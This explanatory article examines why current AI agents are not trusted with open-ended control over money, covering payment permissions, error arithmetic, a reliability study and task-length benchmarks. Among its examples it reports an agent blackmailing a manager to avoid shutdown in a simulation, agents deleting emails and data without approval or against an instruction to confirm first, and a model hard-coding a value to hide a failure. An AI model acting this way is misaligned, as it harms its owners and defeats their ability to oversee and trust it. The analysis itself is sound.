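# Why people doubt that current AI can be trusted with open-ended control over money and critical decisions

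## What would it mean to give an AI open-ended control?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a bank account. As of the end of 2026, agents buy goods and trade shares for ordinary customers, and companies use them for jobs such as maintaining software. OpenAI and Meta, which run two of the most prominent consumer agents, still require the customer to approve each purchase, and several large American banks do not let outside agents into customer accounts. These restrictions reflect doubt about whether current AI systems are dependable enough to handle money, or similarly important decisions in fields such as medicine, when nobody checks each step.

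The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, draft documents and write code. On its own, such a model is a chatbot. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of shopping for a shirt. A chatbot suggests one and waits, while an agent can use the shopper's account to order it. Software around the model, called the scaffold, makes this possible. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with the tool it wants to use, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model signals that the job is finished. Nobody writes out the steps beforehand. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, describes an agent that could in theory receive a colleague's message,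 compose a reply and send it.

### How an agent gets access to money

An agent can spend only what another system allows, and there are several ways to set that limit. With a stored card, the usual method is a token that stands in for the real card. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, works this way. The customer adds a card once and approves a purchase, and the card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* ties a payment token to a maximum amount and an expiry date, which limits the damage if the token is misused.

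A customer can give an agent access to a bank or brokerage account by handing over a username and password, but the agent can then do everything the customer can. A more careful method is OAuth, a protocol that many websites use, in which the customer authorises an application once and the application receives an access token to present on later visits. Luitel points out that the token may not match the customer's current instruction. A customer may have approved it weeks ago for purchases in general, then tell the agent today to "find a shirt, but do not buy it". If the agent tries to buy the shirt anyway, the shop receives a valid token and completes the sale, because the instruction stayed inside the agent provider's system. Some brokers prefer the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools, because it lets the broker control which functions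 the model can reach.

Robinhood, an American brokerage, gives each agent its own trading account, separate from the customer's. A cryptocurrency wallet has the fewest safeguards, because anyone who can use its secret key can send its contents anywhere, with no bank to question the payment. An agent with the key can therefore spend the whole balance unless the owner has set limits.

### Four grades of authority

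The lowest grade is advising, where the agent reads and recommends, and a person acts. A household can link its accounts to ChatGPT and ask about budgeting or unusual spending, but OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot execute transactions in them (Gulf News, *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*). The brokerage Charles Schwab works with a version of Anthropic's Claude for financial advisers and restricts it to read-only access (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

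The next arrangement is acting after approval, also known as a human in the loop. The agent prepares an action but doesn't carry it out until a person agrees. In a household example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the customer approves. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, relays OpenAI's account of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The agent noticed the missing invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the tester approved.

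An agent acting within hard limits doesn't need approval for each action, because ordinary software outside the model blocks anything beyond those limits. Robinhood (2026) sells a credit card for agents on these terms. The customer connects the agent to a virtual card, sets a spending limit that the agent cannot change, and chooses whether to also require manual approval. A small manufacturer could similarly let an agent reorder parts from three named suppliers, up to $5,000 a month, and have the bank refuse every other payment.

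Open-ended control goes further by letting the agent choose both the steps of a task and the intermediate aims, without anyone approving individual actions or limiting it to a narrow list of permitted ones. A household would give an agent this much control by granting it full powers over the family's accounts and instructing it to make the family better off. The agent would then decide whether to pay down the mortgage, buy shares or borrow to invest. A company would do the same by handing over its bank account with the instruction to turn a profit, leaving prices, suppliers and contracts to the agent.

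People's doubts are about this last grade, above all where the sums are large or the decisions critical. Advice is much less contentious. Schwab, among the firms most publicly wary of outside agents, is giving its own customers an AI assistant. The line between this last grade and the one below it is blurry. Robinhood, for example, lets customers set an agent to hunt for trades overnight. That is a bounded experiment if the agent's account holds $500, but if it holds a family's entire savings, the limit offers little protection.

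People can also be wrong about which grade of control they have granted. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete emails from her inbox until she shut down the computer. According to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a case collection from the accountancy body ICAEW, Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. Yue had meant the agent to act only after she approved. But the approval rule was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and no outside software enforced it, so in practice the agent could act on the inbox without her approval.

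### Ability, reliability and aims

Arguments about trust often conflate three separate questions: whether a system can do a task, whether it does it every time, and whether its actions serve what its owner wants. A good demonstration shows only that the system can do the task. Cohen quotes Josh Brown, who runs the advisory firm Ritholtz Wealth Management, on an agent from the startup Instinct. Without being prompted, the agent had booked an Uber that fit Brown's flight and vehicle preferences, and Brown wrote that no AI tool had ever impressed him so much. The booking is decent evidence that the agent can arrange a car, but very little evidence that it would do so reliably.

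Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs, and how well it holds up under small changes. Yue tested OpenClaw on a dummy inbox before using it on the real one. The agent could do the task, but it failed when the inbox got bigger. McDonald's had a similar problem with an automated drive-through system that it began testing with IBM in 2021. Customers posted stories of ice cream topped with bacon and orders for hundreds of chicken nuggets, and the company ended the trial three years later. Even a small error rate becomes a serious problem when an agent has to get many steps right in a row.

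Another concern is what an AI aims to do. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic placed an agent in a simulated company with access to a manager's emails. The emails mentioned that the agent might be shut down and revealed that the manager was having an affair, and the agent turned to blackmail. ICAEW includes the episode among its cases, though a simulation can't show how often agents would do this in real offices. The problem was not a lack of skill, so making the agent more capable or more consistent would not have helped the manager.

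If an agent buys a shirt after the customer has said not to, it may have misread the instruction, lost track of it, or worked towards some other goal, such as completing orders. These failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside because they all lead to the same charge on the card, but each needs a different fix.

### Why reversibility matters more than difficulty

The difficulty of a task affects how often an agent makes mistakes, but not how much harm each mistake does. If an agent books a restaurant table for Friday when the household wanted Saturday, someone notices, cancels and rebooks, and at worst the restaurant keeps a deposit. If the agent wires $40,000 to the wrong account, the sending bank can ask for the money back, but there may be nothing to return if the recipient has already moved it. Yet the booking is arguably the harder task, because the agent has to navigate an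 unfamiliar website and find a free slot that suits several people, whereas the wire needs little more than an account number and a sum.

The average cost of errors per action can be estimated as *p* × *L* × *u*, where *p* is the chance of an error, *L* is the sum at stake and *u* is the share of that sum that nobody can recover. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent gets one booking in 20 wrong and each mistake permanently loses $10. Errors then cost an average of 50 cents per booking. If the agent gets one transfer in 1,000 wrong and each mistake permanently loses the full $40,000, errors cost an average of $40 per transfer. That is eighty times as much, even though the agent is fifty times less likely to get a transfer wrong. The average also understates the harm from transfers, because a household that has lost its savings cannot make them up from the 999 payments that went through.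 Rare losses that are large enough to outweigh many ordinary gains are called tail losses.

Card payments fall between the booking and the wire in how easily they can be undone, because customers can dispute a charge. Fortune (2026) reported that Visa will handle disputes over agents' purchases by essentially the same rules as any other, based on whether the customer intended to buy and whether the shop processed the sale correctly. That may be part of why consumer agents started with cards. Similarly, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, says some clients already trade through language models, but the firm does not let those models move money. A client who makes a poor share purchase usually still has shares to sell, but may be unable to recover anything from a transfer to a stranger.

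Having a person watch is a weak safeguard against actions that nobody can undo. ICAEW reports that the founder of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, was monitoring an AI agent when it deleted company data in nine seconds.

### What consumer agents may do at the end of 2026

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, appeared in September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and between tasks it uses read-only tools to look through the customer's connected apps for ways to help. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) adds that Plus users in the US also gained ChatGPT Wallet, and that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Dots still need approval to spend money. For every purchase, the customer reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.

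Meta's Muse, also launched in September, works under similar rules. It can fill in forms and negotiate for its user, but Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse will check with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. When Muse reached the UK in November, shoppers had to approve each purchase separately, even if they had a saved payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). A separate program, Sentinel, controls Muse's internet access and can allow a proposed action, block it or refer it to the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can do lower-risk tasks with permission given earlier, partly because Meta's executives worry that people who are asked constantly will approve requests by reflex.

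Standing permissions can also cause small problems. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had allowed Muse to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace and expected it to ask him again before arranging any visit. Muse arranged a pickup without his knowledge, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes and left with nothing.

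Robinhood gives agents more freedom. Since late September, all of its roughly 29 million customers have been able to use trading agents, and approving each trade is optional. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports more than 150,000 accounts opened for agents through an earlier, more technical version, and nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. If those accounts produced all of that traffic, each averaged about 200 transactions a day, more than most people would want to approve by hand.

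Some businesses also restrict what agents may do. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, and the restaurant service Resy deletes the accounts of people who use them.

### Sceptics and optimists

Sceptics hold that a person, or at least the bank, should keep control over money leaving an account. Wurster says there is "too much risk" to clients and to Schwab in letting language models move funds. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has barred outside agents from customer accounts, citing security. Bank of America's Brian Moynihan wants a human involved in authorising payments, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). The same report notes that Schwab objects to outside agents that run on borrowed credentials beyond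 its control, not to AI as such. Banks also have a commercial motive. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could drain cheap deposits by moving customers' cash to wherever it earns more interest.

Optimists expect people to hand over more as they get used to agents, and think the gains justify it. Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, presents trading agents as a way to give ordinary investors tools that only hedge funds and big banks used to have. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, foresees a personal agent that works around the clock on its owner's finances, health and career. Vishal Shah, who oversees AI products at Meta, says in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* that users have to get "more and more comfortable with giving it access to more". All three are selling agents, and Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new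 AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. OpenAI's stated next step is more modest. It expects users to delegate purchases completely in time, but within limits on spending, category or period, which would still fall short of open-ended control.

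## Why is a high success rate not enough?

An agent's chance of finishing a whole job without a mistake is lower than its success rate on any single step, and it falls as the job gets longer. A success rate also gives every failure the same weight, which hides the risk of a rare but very large loss.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a company has an agent pay its monthly bills, and the job takes 100 steps, such as opening invoices, matching them to orders and entering amounts. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so a mistake at one doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes all 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, so most months would contain a mistake. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. To get through 99 months out of 100 without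 a mistake, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

People also tend to give better agents longer jobs, which offsets some of the improvement in reliability. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step job without an error, and an agent that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a 1,000-step job.

The same arithmetic applies when an agent repeats a whole task. Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then:

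pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (pass@5), but only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). A high pass@5 helps a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works, but a company that needs five payments to reach the right suppliers depends on pass^5.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. Say a company's invoices come in ten equally common formats. One agent gets 90% of invoices right in every format, so its chance of getting five in a row right is 59%. Another gets nine formats right every time and the tenth wrong every time. Its average is also 90%, but the company can solve the problem by sending the tenth format to a person. Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion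 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### When agents catch their own mistakes

The 37% figure assumes that the agent never corrects its mistakes. In practice, agents can often notice and repair them. If an agent repairs a share *c* of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). An agent with a 1% error rate that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes has a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired mistakes. If it repairs only half of them, the chance is 61%.

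Some evidence suggests that checking helps. Kirgis (2025), a researcher at Princeton University, presented an automated analysis of 2,184 agent runs from a testing project called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could double-check a candidate solution. That doesn't prove the checking caused the success, since tasks with easily checked answers may also be easier to solve.

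Sometimes an agent seems to fix a problem but only hides it. In one of the project's tasks, an agent had to reproduce the results of a scientific paper. The model DeepSeek V3 could not render the file it needed, so it answered with a hard-coded value. An agent doing a company's accounts could similarly enter last month's amount if it failed to open an invoice. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), warns that evaluations rarely detect or penalise shortcuts.

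Fixing a mistake also requires some sign that something is wrong. Faulty code often crashes or fails a test, but a payment to the wrong supplier produces the same confirmation as a correct one.

Independence can also fail in the other direction, when one mistake causes more. If an agent records a supplier's bank details wrongly at step 3, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account. For a given error rate, this clustering concentrates mistakes in fewer months, so more months are free of errors but the bad ones are worse. Long sessions can also go wrong gradually. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) recounts how Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long exchanges drifted into invented facts and hostility.

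### When one error outweighs the rest

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a year and gets 99.9% of them right, which leaves ten errors. Almost all are ordinary mistakes, such as duplicate payments, that cost $500 each. But one error in 100 empties the company's $2 million account, so this happens about once a decade on average. The ordinary errors cost about $5,000 a year, while the rare one costs an average of $200,000 a year, nearly 98% of the total.

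A manager couldn't tell this from the agent's 99.9% success rate, and probably couldn't tell from its first year at work either. There is about a 90% chance that a year passes without the large loss, and that year's records would lead the manager to estimate the cost of errors at roughly $5,000. Greater accuracy might not help much if it comes from reducing the common errors. Halving those would save about $2,500 a year but wouldn't reduce the $200,000.

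A hard limit caps the loss without changing the agent. If the company gives the agent a separate $20,000 account that only a person can top up, the worst error can cost at most $20,000.

| Type of error | Errors a year | Expected yearly cost with access to $2 million | Expected yearly cost with access to $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($500 each) | 9.9 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Empties the account | 0.1 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
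| Total | 10 | $204,950 | $6,950 |

The limit has to apply to the total, not just to single payments. With only a cap of $10,000 per payment, an agent stuck in a loop could still empty the $2 million account in 200 payments. The limit also creates work, because someone has to refill the small account and handle any bill above $20,000. And it covers only spending, so it would not have stopped OpenClaw from deleting emails from Summer Yue's inbox.

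The protection also shrinks as the balance grows, so a company that gives an agent open-ended control of its whole bank account is again in the situation shown in the $2 million column.

### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

A company needs many trials to show by testing that its agent makes a catastrophic error only very rarely. An agent with a failure rate of *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the company needs enough failure-free trials to bring that probability down to 5%, which is about 3/*p* trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total required rises to about 47,000, with no second failure.

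In the payments example, the account-emptying error happens once in 100,000 payments. To show that an agent makes this error less often than that, the company would need about 300,000 payments without one, which would take 30 years at its current volume.

A large platform can collect trials much faster. Agents on Robinhood complete 300,000 transactions in about 15 minutes. But a log of completed transactions doesn't show which ones were mistakes, so someone has to compare them with what the customers wanted. The trials also apply only to the model and conditions tested. A new model needs its own trials, and an old one may fail more often when conditions change, a problem known as distribution shift.

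Other industries require failure rates too low to confirm by trials alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by direct testing would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Regulators therefore also require flight software to always produce the same output from the same input. In nuclear power, engineers model how a plant could fail and estimate how likely each path to an accident is.

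In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. This definition is hard to apply to an AI agent because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, it requires a clear idea of failure, a known range of demands and stable operating conditions. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, which may or may not count as a failure. It can also meet web pages and requests that nobody listed beforehand, and the software around it keeps changing.

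### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, chose to start with measurement and leave a formal theory for later. They had reason to think the subject mattered to the public. In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, which they cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Their study splits reliability into four dimensions, drawn from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car safety, and measures them with twelve metrics:

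- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives when tools fail, data arrive in a different format, or a customer words the request differently.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety has a narrow meaning here: how often the agent breaks the rules of its job, and how serious the breaches are.

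The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a high average.

Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency on each task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. In their example, an airline agent approves the same refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. If the customer is entitled to the refund, *p̂* is 0.6 and the score is 0.04, close to the minimum of zero. Success in four runs scores 0.36, and success in all five scores 1. Failure in all five also scores 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent.

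The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works for a simulated airline, talks to a simulated customer, and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. A run succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the researchers used only the other 26.

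The protocol called for five runs of each task. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as server load and rounding in the hardware. They also had another model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations (one ended "latest census pls"). In separate runs, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a time-out or server error, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o then checked the transcripts for broken rules.

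### What improved and what barely did

The table below shows a selection of the results by model from the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The τ-bench rows come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The GAIA rows come from the dashboard's *Benchmark* page. Scores other than accuracy and rule-keeping run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The GPT-5.2 rows are for the standard version, because the study tested the version with extended reasoning separately.

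| Model (release) | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Runs with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 100% |
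| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 100% |

Calibration has improved a lot. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. On τ-bench, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 11 for GPT-5.5.

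Agents also got better at following rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. But the remaining violations were nearly as serious as before. Average severity fell only from 0.7 to 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1, although the GPT-5.5 figure is based on only a handful of cases. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, ahead of skipped identity checks, unauthorised changes and bent policies. This is probably the study's most relevant finding for anyone considering giving an agent control of money.

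Consistency improved much less than accuracy. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, while outcome consistency rose from 0.58 to 0.60. A score of 0.60 means that at least four tasks in ten had mixed results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to attempt a task. Google's models are an exception. Princeton University's *Provider* page for the company shows that Gemini 3.5 Flash was far more accurate on GAIA than Gemini 2.5 Pro and had clearly higher outcome consistency.

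The τ-bench results are more encouraging than they look from the consistency scores. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/78, which fits three scored runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five in the protocol. If so, GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13 tasks every time and six only some of the time, while GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 every time and five only some of the time. An airline could therefore rely on GPT-5.5 for about 50% more tasks than GPT-5.2, but the results would still vary between runs on nearly as many tasks.

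If an agent could tell which of its answers were doubtful, its owner could send those to a person. The study calls this ability discrimination, and measures it as the chance that a successful task got a higher confidence rating than a failed one. Random ratings would score 0.5. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57, well below the 0.73 of Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model. A model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every payment, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the owner decide which payments to check.

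Technical faults such as time-outs had little effect on most models, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the task. GPT-5.5 lost about 9% of its accuracy on GAIA when tasks were reworded, and GPT-5.2 lost about 27%. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 lost none. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how constrained the tasks are. An airline request in τ-bench leads to one of a few valid actions however the customer phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to a completely different web search. GPT-5.5 is also less consistent on GAIA, with an overall consistency score of 0.61 compared with 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. The weaker GAIA results count against open-ended control in particular, because an agent that chooses its own steps and aims is working under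 conditions more like GAIA's.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The size of the improvement depends partly on how it is measured. Averaged over both benchmarks, the overall reliability score is 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.87 for the best model, which cuts the distance from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Claude 3 Haiku scores this high despite failing five tasks in six, because consistent failure counts as consistency and most models do well on robustness. The average also includes fault-handling, which was close to perfect from the start, so it is a poor guide to whether an agent will issue the right refund.

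### How much weight the study can bear

The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do and involve no real money. It used a single scaffold for each, and a different one might have produced different scores. A language model judged whether the agents broke rules, and its judgments aren't fully reliable either. The researchers say their choice of metrics and their way of combining them are partly subjective. Turning off the models' randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. The study didn't include deliberate attacks, such as text planted on a web page to mislead an agent.

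The study also has too few runs to reliably detect rare failures. Even 130 flawless runs, five for each of the 26 airline tasks, would only rule out failure rates above about 2%. So the study can detect an agent that often gets refunds wrong, but could easily miss one that empties an account once in 100,000 payments.

The final version also fixed two problems in the first. The original consistency formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, so older figures quoted from the study are too low. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from copies online, and blocked both routes.

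Raising accuracy improves reliability somewhat, but not enough to make current models reliable. In the τ-bench results, GPT-5.5 solved many more tasks on every attempt. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks keep replacing the ones that models master. Below 100%, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as the two invoice agents described earlier.

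Another objection is that consistency isn't always good. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas each time would be useless. The researchers accept this and suggest that users weight the dimensions to suit the job. Most companies, for example, would want consistent refund decisions. The researchers also argue that more independent agents should meet a higher standard. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

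The study's results also stop at May 2026, so they don't cover Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, or any later model from any company. Anthropic advertises Opus 4.8 for its "consistency and autonomy" on long tasks, a claim the study's method could check. Newer models may well do better, but the study can't show by how much.

### How task length changes the picture

METR measures how an AI agent's chance of success changes with the length of a task. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons describe how hard a task is, not how long the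 agent works on it.

The longest task an agent can handle gets shorter as the required success rate goes up. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, and it has even odds on four-hour tasks. Its odds on one-hour tasks are then four to one, or 80%. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less, and 99.9% only on tasks of about 14 seconds or less.

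Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data in October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). According to the same report, 80% horizons are always much shorter, and more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. The size of the gap is uncertain. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to the same model, the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon would fall to about a third of the current estimate.

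Newer models are becoming too capable for the test to measure well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks, acknowledged that few of them were still too hard for the latest models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of October, it had logged no further updates.

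METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much like those at 50% and 80%, which have followed similar trends. If METR is right, agents will reach any given standard of reliability on steadily longer tasks, and part of the sceptics' case will weaken. But METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and managing a household's finances or running a business is messier than most tasks.

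## Can AI agents adapt when conditions change?

An agent can pass every test and still go wrong later because prices, rules or customers no longer match those in its training or tests, a problem called distribution shift. A new employee also meets unfamiliar conditions, but usually improves with practice. The models inside current agents do not learn from their work in this way.

### How a good agent gets worse without changing

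An agent can become less accurate overall when the mix of cases changes, even if it handles each type of case as well as before. Suppose an agent handles 99% of domestic invoices correctly but only 80% of foreign ones. If 2% of a company's invoices are foreign, the agent gets 98.6% right overall. If the company expands abroad and the foreign share rises to 40%, the agent's accuracy falls to 91.4%, and its error rate is about six times as high.

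In other cases the right answer changes while the inputs look the same. For example, a supplier's contract might end in March but its invoices keep arriving in April, looking exactly like the ones the agent correctly paid all winter. Software can flag an invoice in a strange format more easily than one that looks normal but should no longer be paid.

### Why a model doesn't learn on the job

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so processing a thousand invoices does not change them. A bookkeeper who notices one December that a supplier has billed twice will watch for it the next year, whereas a model may detect the same error but lose that information after the session unless something outside the model records it.

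Models adapt within a session because everything in the conversation so far influences what they write next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs. They improved after he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model the result, but by the end of the session the model had lost what it had learned about his style.

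Developers have several substitutes for lasting learning. One is a long context, which lets a model take in more text at once. An owner could keep a session open for weeks so that the model can still read earlier corrections. But contexts have a maximum length, and early instructions can lose their influence or drop out, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw started deleting her emails.

An agent can also write notes for itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses long sessions into summaries and continues from them. Patel found that it often undid improvements they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reasons for them. Notes can also fail to guide later decisions, as when an AI agent running a shop forgot its own policy. And some skills are hard to put into words. Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one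 mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

With retrieval, the scaffold searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the context. This works for facts that somebody has written down, such as a refund policy. It fails when the search misses the right document or returns an old version. An agent handling what looks like a routine refund also may not search at all.

Retraining changes the weights, but developers must first collect examples of the new conditions, and the model is out of date until they finish. Training on new material can also weaken older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A retrained model needs new safety trials, and a company that retrained its payments agent every week would never complete the 300,000 trial payments in the earlier example. A model that learned continuously from its work would have the same problem, so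 better adaptation could make an agent harder to certify.

### Patel's argument in 2025

In June 2025, Patel argued that a major reason large companies were not using AI to transform their work was that it lacked continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast. They rewrote transcripts, picked clips to post and helped draft essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked. He could not expect a model to improve from the kind of general feedback he gave them, so he still paid a person to rewrite transcripts.

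Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices and filing the return. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

In 2025, AI companies were training models in specific skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Patel (2025) pointed out in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people don't need a special training phase for every piece of software. He expected companies to release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but thought that matching people could take another five to ten years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel in November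 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

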